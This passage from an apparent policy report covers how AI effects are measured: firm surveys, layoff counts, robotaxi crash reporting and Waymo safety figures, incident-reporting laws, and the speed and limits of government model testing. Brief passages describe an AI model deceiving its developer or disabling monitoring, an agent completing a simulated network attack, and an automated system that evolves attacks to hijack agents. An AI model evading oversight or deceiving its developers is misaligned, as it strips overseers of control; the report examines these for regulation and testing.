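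How well a test score predicts real use also depends on how much of the work a person has to do. A novice in a laboratory has to act on the model's advice, so testing only the advice leaves out much of the problem. An AI agent that breaks into a computer network does most of the work itself. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack described earlier without a human user, but this was a smaller gap in the evidence than the lack of defenders.

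The most serious objection is that researchers can observe how the public uses a model only after its release, and no government can recall an open-weight model. Monitoring can record what went wrong, but officials need some evidence about a dangerous capability before release, even if that evidence is weak.

Researchers could run some uplift studies before a model's release if developers gave them early access. An eight-week laboratory trial wouldn't fit in the 30 days of government access under the June 2026 executive order. A study like METR's, with eight hours of work per person, might fit if researchers had chosen the task and recruited participants in advance.

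Benchmarks can help decide which models deserve such a study. Suppose that 10 of 100 models would give novices dangerous help, and a benchmark flags all 10 along with 30 harmless ones. Only a quarter of the flagged models are dangerous, so a flag is a poor reason to ban a model, but the government can run trials on 40 models instead of 100. This works only if a low score reliably means low ability, which requires testers to get the best performance out of each model. It also stops working once the benchmark flags every new model.

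Researchers could test whether models with higher benchmark scores give people more help by running the same benchmarks and the same uplift study on a series of models. The biology trial can't provide this comparison because its participants switched freely between models from three companies. METR could provide it by repeating its fixed task with more than two models.

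## How governments record effects after release

After an AI system is released, governments can study its effects across a whole population instead of among a few dozen volunteers. They can survey firms and households, require companies to report accidents and other incidents, or ask developers how customers use their models. Surveys measure how widely AI is used and how employment is changing, while incident reports record what has gone wrong. Developers mostly keep their usage records private, however, and governments can't estimate risk from a count of incidents without knowing how much people use the system.

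### What firms tell the Census Bureau

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main official source on American firms' use of AI. Its sample is about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six panels, according to material from the National Academies. Each business answers once every 12 weeks for a year, and the Bureau publishes new results every two weeks.

From September 2023 to October 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains. In November 2025 it began asking about use in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Reported use almost doubled between the two versions, according to the trade publication TechInformed,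 so a chart that joins them shows a sudden increase that came from the new wording. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that use still grew 68% under the old wording in the year to September 2025.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, with the new question, between 17% and 20% of firms said they were using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June was in line with those plans. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* uses Census data to show that by August 2026 about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using AI.

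Because large firms use AI more, the answer also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but 32% when it weights firms by employment. The second figure is the share of workers whose employer uses AI somewhere, not the share who use it themselves. In a November 2025 survey of individuals, about 41% reported using generative AI for work, according to Allen. A minister who wants to know how many people work with AI therefore needs a survey of individuals rather than of firms.

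None of these figures measures an effect. A firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that has replaced its whole support desk with AI would both answer yes.

### Jobs lost, and jobs lost to AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys American households and employers every month. It can show that fewer people work in an occupation or that layoffs have risen in an industry, but its regular figures don't record whether AI was the reason.

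Economists try to fill the gap by comparing groups of workers. Suppose employment falls by 6% in occupations whose tasks AI can do and by 2% in other office jobs. The difference of 4 percentage points is an estimate of AI's effect if both groups would otherwise have fared equally, but they might not have. For instance, software firms use a lot of AI and are also sensitive to interest rates, so a rise in rates could produce the same pattern. Economists can make a better comparison with records of when each firm adopted AI. Chen and Stratton used such records in their study of coding tools, described earlier, to look at employment as well as productivity.

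Counts of layoffs that employers attribute to AI depend on what those employers choose to disclose. The best-known American count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and records the reasons employers give when they announce cuts. New York State added a question about automation to its compulsory layoff notices in 2025. In both cases, employers have reasons to shade their answers. Attributing cuts to AI may please investors more than admitting that sales are down, while a company that fears bad publicity may call the same cuts a restructuring.

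Even an honest employer can't easily tell what would have happened without AI. A company might cut 500 jobs and blame AI, when it would have cut 400 of them anyway because it had lost a big customer. The layoff tally would record 500 losses, although AI caused only 100. A second company might use AI to avoid replacing 300 people who retire. Those 300 jobs would be gone, but the tally would record none because nobody was laid off. The first error overstates AI's effect and the second understates it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Layoff counts still quickly show economists where to look, since they list companies and dates that can be checked against payroll records.

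### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The most developed American system for recording harm from AI covers cars. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which unlike NIST is a regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes. Under the current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

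The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the human driver has to stay fully engaged. The order requires reports from the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026, but not from private owners.

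A company must consider reporting any crash on a public road if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds beforehand. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

- Companies have five days from learning of a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". For automated driving systems, a crash after which a vehicle needed towing also counts.
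- Companies have until the 15th of the following month to report less serious crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. These count if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

The June 2025 amendment loosened the rules. It abolished a one-day deadline, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes, and introduced the $1,000 threshold. It also ended duplicate reports of the same crash by several companies, and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. NHTSA estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the paperwork, down from 31,319. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) that the changes dropped some reports and did little about companies that under-report. The changes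 also make trends harder to interpret. A light bump from another car to a stationary robotaxi no longer generates a report, so the number of reports can fall even if safety hasn't improved.

NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,700 involving Level 2 systems, but the two figures are not comparable. Level 2 systems are in millions of privately owned cars, and the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than a rival only because it learns of more. Companies also don't have to tell the agency how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel.

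Several organisations asked for changes to the reports in spring 2026, and NHTSA declined to add mileage. It describes the order as an early-warning system for finding defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. This is reasonable given the order's original purpose, since one detailed report of a car that failed to stop for a school bus may be enough to open an investigation, whatever the fleet's mileage. But reports without mileage are little help to a city deciding which robotaxi company to admit. NHTSA could still add mileage when it turns the order into a permanent regulation, as it plans to do. In 2025 it was considering whether that rule should require fleet sizes and miles travelled, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*.

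### Are robotaxis safer than people?

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, voluntarily publishes its mileage, so its crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers. Waymo (2026) announced its latest figures on 24 September, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June. The table shows crashes that injured anyone, regardless of who was at fault.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Difference |
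|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. They were in 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected, a reduction of 95%. Three is a small number, but if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%, accounting for chance alone.

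Most of the argument is about the benchmark for human drivers. Waymo takes police-reported crashes and total miles driven from the counties where it operates, limits both to passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It raises the injury figure because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high, relative to human drivers, as it is.

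*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed article, describes the method, but each adjustment involves a judgement. The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that the true figure may differ between cities. Without it, the overall benchmark would drop from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. The choice of city also matters, because the human benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rate varies little in the table. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but over half of the crashes expected from human drivers, so an error in its benchmark would affect the total more than an error in any other city's.

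A more basic objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and old cars without automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that included a comparison with newer cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. New safety features therefore explain little of the gap, although the insurer, Swiss Re, did the study with Waymo. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober and attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The average driver is the right comparison for a government that wants to know whether replacing today's drivers would prevent injuries, but not for a passenger choosing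 between a robotaxi and a careful professional driver.

The result also depends on which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds. The result applies only to the conditions in which Waymo has driven. The benchmark leaves out freeways, the five cities get little snow, and Waymo can't adjust its comparison for the time of day, though crashes are more frequent late at night.

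Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are rare. If human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to establish with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and few operators will reach that distance soon.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) points out that the company with the best data on a system also has an interest in the conclusion. Waymo reduces this problem by using crash reports that it must file with NHTSA anyway and by letting anyone download the data, but outsiders still depend on the company for the mileage. But the benchmark for injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear, and none of the objections implies an error close to that size. There is strong evidence that Waymo's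 service causes fewer injuries than average human driving on the same streets. This evidence doesn't carry over to other companies, which may drive differently and don't all publish their miles.

### Incident reports for general-purpose AI

A chatbot or coding agent can cause harm in more ways than a car, and lawmakers have only begun to decide which harms a developer must report.

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets firmer deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the Act's main rules for these systems apply,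 their providers will generally have 15 days to report, or ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of infrastructure. They will have to report as soon as they establish a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers a narrower range of harms but includes some events in which nobody is hurt. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers catastrophic harm, as well as deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception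 shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Reports under the two laws would therefore cover different events, and adding them together would produce a meaningless total. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and a user ended up in hospital, the European definition could cover it, while California's normally would not. If a model disabled its developer's monitoring and staff caught it before any harm followed, California would receive a report, but the European definition might not apply.

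The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025 to make records of AI incidents compatible. It lists 29 items of information about an incident, including the type of harm and the system involved, and treats seven as essential. The framework can help governments describe the same incident in the same way, but it is voluntary and can't make a company disclose an incident.

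### The missing denominator

Neither law requires developers to state, next to their incidents, how much people use the model. Without that figure a count is hard to interpret, as a simple equation shows:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

Suppose use of a model triples in a year, harms per use fall by half, and the share of harms reported stays the same. Reports rise by 50%. If that share also doubles after a well-publicised lawsuit, reports triple. An official who sees only the tripled reports might call for an emergency rule, even though the developer has halved the harms per use.

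Even complete crash reports can be misleading on their own. Waymo's cars were in 48% fewer rear-end collisions per mile than human drivers, yet these collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The share is high because Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes of other types, including 96% fewer collisions at intersections. Someone who saw only the crash reports might wrongly conclude that the cars are bad at avoiding rear-end collisions.

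Most AI incidents don't have to be reported, so researchers rely on databases that volunteers and organisations compile from the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by comparing automated-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, with the collision reports that companies testing in California must file with the state. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The paper also used each series to classify every month by how serious the problem was, and the classifications matched 15% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance.

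Part of the mismatch arises because the database includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. But news coverage is an unreliable sample even within one state, because the press will report on a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian for weeks but won't report a scraped bumper.

For deepfakes, there is no official count to compare with and no equivalent of miles driven. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of "stars" that programmers had given to deepfake software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A star is closer to a bookmark than to a record of use, so people could make many more deepfakes with a program without changing the estimate. The researchers treat the result as a description of reporting, not a measure of risk.

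Some researchers propose that governments borrow from public health and have a panel of experts judge which phase a type of harm has reached, from "rare" to "endemic", instead of waiting for an exact rate. Experts can bring in knowledge that a database lacks, such as when a company launched in a new city. In the trial on vehicles, the researchers assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so an increase in incidents mostly reflected more driving. But a monitoring system is partly meant to detect when cars do become less safe.

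Such judgements are in high demand. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later The Guardian described the post as a "study" that had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST has studied why AI systems are hard to monitor after release. In spring 2025 CAISI held three workshops with more than 250 participants from companies, universities and federal agencies, and its staff reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; AI 800-4) sorts the results into six kinds of monitoring: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society. The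 report deliberately leaves out adoption and wider economic trends, so its findings aren't linked to the surveys of firms.

The participants' most general complaint was that nobody had agreed on what to monitor or how. One said it was unclear where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Incident databases use different criteria. Participants also noticed that these databases depend on news coverage, a dependence that Abraham and colleagues later measured.

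Information about how AI is used is also split between companies. A developer may sell access to its model to a second company, which builds an app that a third company gives to its staff. The developer sees the requests but may not know what the app is for, while the employer knows the purpose but can't inspect the model. Some staff also use AI for work through personal accounts that their employer can't see, which may explain part of the gap between the 18% of firms and the 41% of individuals who report using AI.

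Participants said that companies have little reason to report their own failures, since disclosure can bring lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. Monitoring also costs money that customers may not want to pay. Harms spread thinly over thousands of people, such as a slight loss of skill, may never be recorded as incidents. Open-weight models are the hardest to monitor because their developers have no usage records.

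A common reporting form would clear up confusion over where to report, and a legal duty to report would strengthen the incentive to do so, but neither would show how people use an open-weight model. Gathering evidence of harm also conflicts with protecting privacy, because the logs that would show a harm most clearly contain people's medical worries and business secrets.

AI 800-4 lists what experts find difficult, but it doesn't estimate how often each problem occurs or test a remedy. Agents have become more capable since the workshops behind the report, so the difficulties it lists in tracking their activity are probably more pressing now. NIST has since issued key practices for responding to incidents, but these cover training and evaluation, not the period after release.

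### The usage records that developers hold

Developers of models that run on their own servers already have most of the usage data that governments lack and need to calculate rates. They know how many people use a model, how often and for what, how many requests it refuses, and how many accounts they close for misuse. No statistical office could collect this from a survey, since few people could say how many questions they asked a chatbot last month, let alone classify them.

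Companies publish some data on how people use their AI models. Anthropic built a tool called Clio that uses a language model to summarise conversations and group them by subject, so analysts can see patterns without reading individual chats. Researchers have also published an analysis of how people use ChatGPT. Rao and colleagues report several limits that Clio's developers acknowledge. The tool can't establish why somebody asked a question, and a student and a burglar may ask the same one about locks. Patterns among Claude's users may not hold for other products. Conversations also don't show what people did with the answers, so they are a record of how people use AI but not of its effects.

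Each company also decides what data to release, when, and in which categories, which is a problem for governments. If one company counts "coding" by conversation and another by user, nobody can add their figures together. A company can also stop publishing when the figures become awkward.

Governments could compare developers' incident rates if they required each developer to report its total number of conversations along with its serious incidents. Suppose developer A reports 200 serious incidents and developer B reports 50. If A's model handled a billion conversations and B's handled 100 million, A had 0.2 incidents per million conversations and B had 0.5, so B had the higher rate despite having fewer incidents. The comparison requires only two totals from each developer, and neither reveals anything about an individual user.

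Choosing the unit is harder for AI than it was for cars. A one-line question about a recipe and an agent that works on a company's network for eight hours might both count as one conversation, though the agent has far more opportunity to do damage. Regulators would probably need separate totals for chat and agents, and perhaps for sensitive subjects such as medicine. They would also have to remember that, as with crash reports, a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them.

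Public bodies could get access to company records in several ways. The simplest is to require developers to file regular totals, much as NHTSA has considered doing with miles driven. A statistical office could keep the figures confidential and publish only aggregates, as the Census Bureau does with firms' answers. A second model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. A third option is software that lets an outsider run an approved calculation on a company's records without seeing them. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops such tools, according to NIST's list of the centre's releases.

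Regular totals are the best place to start because they cost little and raise few privacy concerns. To find out whether AI contributed to a particular harm, researchers would need the deeper forms of access as well as information from outside the company, such as hospital or police records. Surveys of firms and individuals may remain the only way to estimate use of open-weight models, so adding a question about which models people run would be useful.

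## Whether measurement can keep pace with new models

Surveys and incident reports arrive months after people start using a model. Officials who need an answer sooner have to rely on tests, which can also come late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, a day after Moonshot AI released the more capable Kimi K3.

### From release to report

The table shows how long four reports on Chinese open-weight models took.

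| Model | Released | Weights public | Report | Days from release to report | Next Chinese model with its own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | same day | 12 Dec 2025 | 36 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (tested April 2026) |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | same day | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Kimi K3 (16 July) |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | planned for 27 July | 23 July 2026 | 7 | GLM-5.3 (14 August) |
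| GLM-5.3 | 14 Aug 2026 | about 28 Aug | 17 Sept 2026 | 34 | none by early December |

The dates come from CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, its page on GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026), its joint report with UK AISI, and NIST's list of the centre's releases. Fasano and colleagues give the date of the GLM-5.3 assessment. That assessment and the later drafts also qualify ABC News's November report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. American models tested under CAISI's agreements have no comparable dates because the centre shares those results confidentially.

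For an open-weight model, the most important deadline is the day the weights become public, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Only the Kimi K3 report met that deadline, by four days. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's report still came out about 20 days after the weights. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment on 30 October, eleven weeks after the release, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026).

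The Kimi K3 report was quick partly because it covered little. The model's overall hacking rating came from a single benchmark, and UK AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were released. Two institutes also shared the work, so this one case can't show how much of the speed came from the extra staff and how much from the smaller set of tests.

Some of the delay comes after the testing. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it nine days later. The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day it was published. If CAISI had published the report on 8 July, it would have appeared eight days before Kimi K3 instead of one day after.

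How much a month's delay matters depends on the decision. An agency choosing software for next year can wait for the report. The arrival of Kimi K3 didn't make the findings about GLM-5.2 wrong. A hospital's security staff can't wait that long, because attackers can use a new open-weight model on the day it comes out.

### Guidance and surveys are slower

NIST takes much longer to produce guidance than to report on a single model. Its draft on uplift studies, released on 24 November 2026, is open for comment for 90 days, until 22 February. Three models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came out within 59 days.

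Other comment periods are shorter. NIST (2026) allowed 39 days for comments on a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems, focusing on agents. A draft framework to help organisations design their own AI tests was open for comment until 6 October, eight weeks after the notice in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). But CAISI's draft on automated benchmarks still had no final version eight months after comments closed.

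Work that starts with a workshop takes longer still. In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss how organisations should handle AI incidents, such as attacks on AI systems or harmful malfunctions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November, nearly six months later. The report lists further work, including an update to NIST's guidelines on responding to cyberattacks.

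These delays are less serious than they look. Advice to assign participants at random or report margins of error doesn't go out of date when a new model appears, and outsiders' comments can catch mistakes that would otherwise spread to many studies. Testers can also use a draft before the final version appears, as the international network of institutes has done with the draft on benchmarks. Advice about particular technology goes out of date sooner. Guidance on monitoring chatbots may be of little use to a company that has switched to agents by the time the final text appears.

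The Paperwork Reduction Act can also slow surveys. A federal agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or firms must first get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), even if answering is voluntary. The agency normally publishes its plan for 60 days of public comment, revises it and sends it to OMB, and then the public has another 30 days to comment, so the comment periods alone take 90 days. NHTSA's estimate of the time companies spend on crash reports comes from a notice under this law.

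The Paperwork Reduction Act applies to collecting information from the public, so it doesn't slow down benchmarks, which test models. It affects most of the evidence that benchmarks don't provide, such as surveys of workers and questionnaires for people who try out an AI system. CAISI could question three developers without OMB approval. However, OMB's rules presume that a request to a whole industry reaches at least ten respondents, so a question to every frontier developer would probably need approval.

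Clearance also helps measurement, because a badly worded question can spoil years of data, as happened with the Census Bureau's old question about AI. OMB can approve a general plan for a series of small surveys in advance, which lets an agency send out each one quickly. The individual questions then get less scrutiny, so this route suits a short questionnaire for testers better than a national statistic.

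### Tests wear out

A test can become useless before an institute has finished writing guidance on how to use it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of them and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. The choice of set-up therefore affected the score more than the choice between the two models.

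Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, lasted a little longer. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

CAISI's own mathematics tests are also saturated. In the GLM-5.2 report, all five models scored at least 95% on all three tests. On one of them, SMT, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error. But on ExploitBench, which is far from saturated, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

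The rating method described earlier shows how much information a saturated test loses. If a model tries n equally hard problems and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its estimated ability is roughly

1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p))

SMT has 58 problems. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its ability estimate is 0.26, or 46 points on CAISI's scale. If it solves 97%, the standard error is 0.77, or 134 points. American models were gaining nearly 60 points a month, so once models solve nearly all the problems, the test can't reliably distinguish between those released a month or two apart.

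CAISI replaces its tests often. Of the eight benchmarks in its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, four had become "historical" by July 2026. It still uses the old results to calculate its ratings, which lets it compare models that were never given the same tests. If model A was tested only on the old benchmarks, model C only on the new ones and model B on both, B's results show how hard the two sets are relative to each other, so A and C can be compared. An institute that replaced all its tests at once, without running older models on the new ones, would have to start its trend line again.

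### Money and people

CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News, and its British counterpart has about eight times as much. If one employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

Computing is probably the smaller problem for ordinary benchmarks. CAISI limits each of its 285 hacking puzzles to 1 million weighted tokens, or 285 million in total. It lists DeepSeek V4's price as $3.48 per million output tokens. If a weighted token costs about the same as an output token, running the whole set once costs at most about $1,000. The best American models cost more, and long simulated attacks use many more tokens, but these sums are still small compared with a salary.

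Studies with people are much more expensive. If the participants in the uplift study from the earlier calculation, two groups of 86, each worked eight hours at $50 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $69,000. Recruiting and supervising them and judging their work would add to the cost. A laboratory study also needs equipment and weeks of each participant's time. A small institute can therefore run every new model through its benchmarks but has to choose a few for studies with people.

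Hiring is a harder constraint than the price of tokens. In March 2026 NIST asked its outside advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster. The centre has lost two directors this year, and by November the head of NIST was filling in as director. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

CAISI makes up for some of this by borrowing experts. It chairs a task force on AI and national security whose members include the energy and homeland security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. A chemist from another agency can help judge a dangerous answer without joining CAISI's staff, though that agency can recall the chemist. CAISI also gets private benchmarks from outside organisations such as METR and SecureBio, so it does not have to write every test itself.

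### Access comes late and by consent

The quickest way for a tester to save time is to start before a model's release. In March, CAISI had agreements with three frontier developers that allowed this. Starting early doesn't shorten the testing itself. With 30 days of early access, a team that needs 22 days for its usual benchmarks could finish before the release, but it would have only eight days to investigate a surprising result.

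Public release may also be the wrong starting point. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. CAISI included the model in its July report, but it depended on Anthropic's cooperation to test a system that ordinary customers couldn't use. A developer can also use a model internally for months, for instance to write code or do research, and a test timed to the public release would come too late to catch an accident during that period.

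The companies' warning to the NSA and CAISI about progress on breaking encryption shows that developers sometimes report such work early. But those companies had recognised the danger themselves. An institute without regular access to internal models would probably not learn of a danger that the developer had missed.

### Automated testing and shared software

NIST's slides describe CAISI's work on Chinese models as "rapid-fire" evaluation, which depends heavily on automation. A program gives the model thousands of tasks and scores the results, so staff can reuse most of the setup for the next model.

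Automation can make security tests more accurate as well as faster. CAISI has a system that searches for ways to hijack an agent by trying a set of attacks, altering the most promising ones, and repeating until one works. GLM-5.2 had resisted every published attack that CAISI tried. When the system designed new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. Real attackers adapt in the same way, so a fixed list of attacks tends to overstate a model's security. However, this experiment covered only one malicious task and one route of attack.

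Measurements are less accurate for questions that a program can't easily score. CAISI has AI models grade some answers, and any grading mistakes carry over into the results. Its test of sensitive biology questions measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that confidently gives detailed but useless instructions would therefore look more dangerous than one that gives a short, correct answer. An expert could tell the difference, but reading the answers would take days.

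Shared software saves more time. UK AISI's Inspect is a free program for running AI tests, with ready-made benchmarks and a standard scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. CAISI used this scaffold to test DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, ran a science benchmark already available for Inspect, and rebuilt ExploitBench to work with it. Two institutes that use the same software can compare results more easily and repeat each other's tests.

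Institutes that share software are also more likely to make the same mistakes. If Inspect's scaffold handled one model's commands badly, CAISI and UK AISI would both report a low score, and their agreement would look like confirmation. With separate software, their scores would probably differ and someone would investigate. The institutes could keep most of the benefit of sharing by using Inspect for routine tests and repeating a small sample with a different scaffold. The repeat tests would matter most for surprising results, such as DeepSeek V4's weak scores on agent tasks.

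### Benchmarks from contractors

An institute that can't hire enough experts can ask a company to build tests for it. CAISI and Scale AI announced their partnership in February 2025, and FedScoop reported the first benchmark from it, DualChem, on 28 October 2026. The 20-month gap is longer than FrontierMath's Tier 4 lasted, although some of that time presumably went on the agreement rather than on writing questions. Scale's policy chief said the company could "easily" repeat the process in other fields. Later benchmarks may well be quicker, since the two sides now have a working arrangement.

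The government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem. Scale's experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The best of about 30 models got a third of the questions wrong, so the test can still measure some improvement in newer models. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, a problem that an accuracy score alone would not show. Scale expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

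Relying on Scale makes the testing somewhat less independent. Scale sells testing services to private companies as well as to governments, and Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. A contractor could choose questions that favour a customer or an owner, or let the secret questions leak. This is not evidence that DualChem is biased. CAISI could reduce the risk by writing part of each test itself, keeping that part from the contractor, and checking whether the models rank in the same order on both parts.

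Scale wants the government to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That is a sensible division of labour, but it requires CAISI staff who understand chemistry well enough to notice a poor question. So contractors can supplement an institute's experts but can't replace all of them.

### Forecasting from trends

An institute can also estimate the next model's abilities before anyone has tested it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a trends report based on two years of tests in subjects such as hacking, chemistry and biology. CAISI fits a straight line to the ratings of leading models over time.

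UK AISI's July estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months works well as a forecast. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the estimate implied that an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between August and November. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Fasano and colleagues found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete attacks without human help, though this doesn't prove the two are equally good. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI had warned that defenders had only a short time to prepare.

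The same example shows how a forecast can fail. A forecast made in April 2026 from the 2025 gap of six to ten months would have put an open-weight equivalent between October and February, but GLM-5.3 would have arrived two months before the earliest date. Forecasts based on past trends are least reliable when progress speeds up, which is when governments most need a warning.

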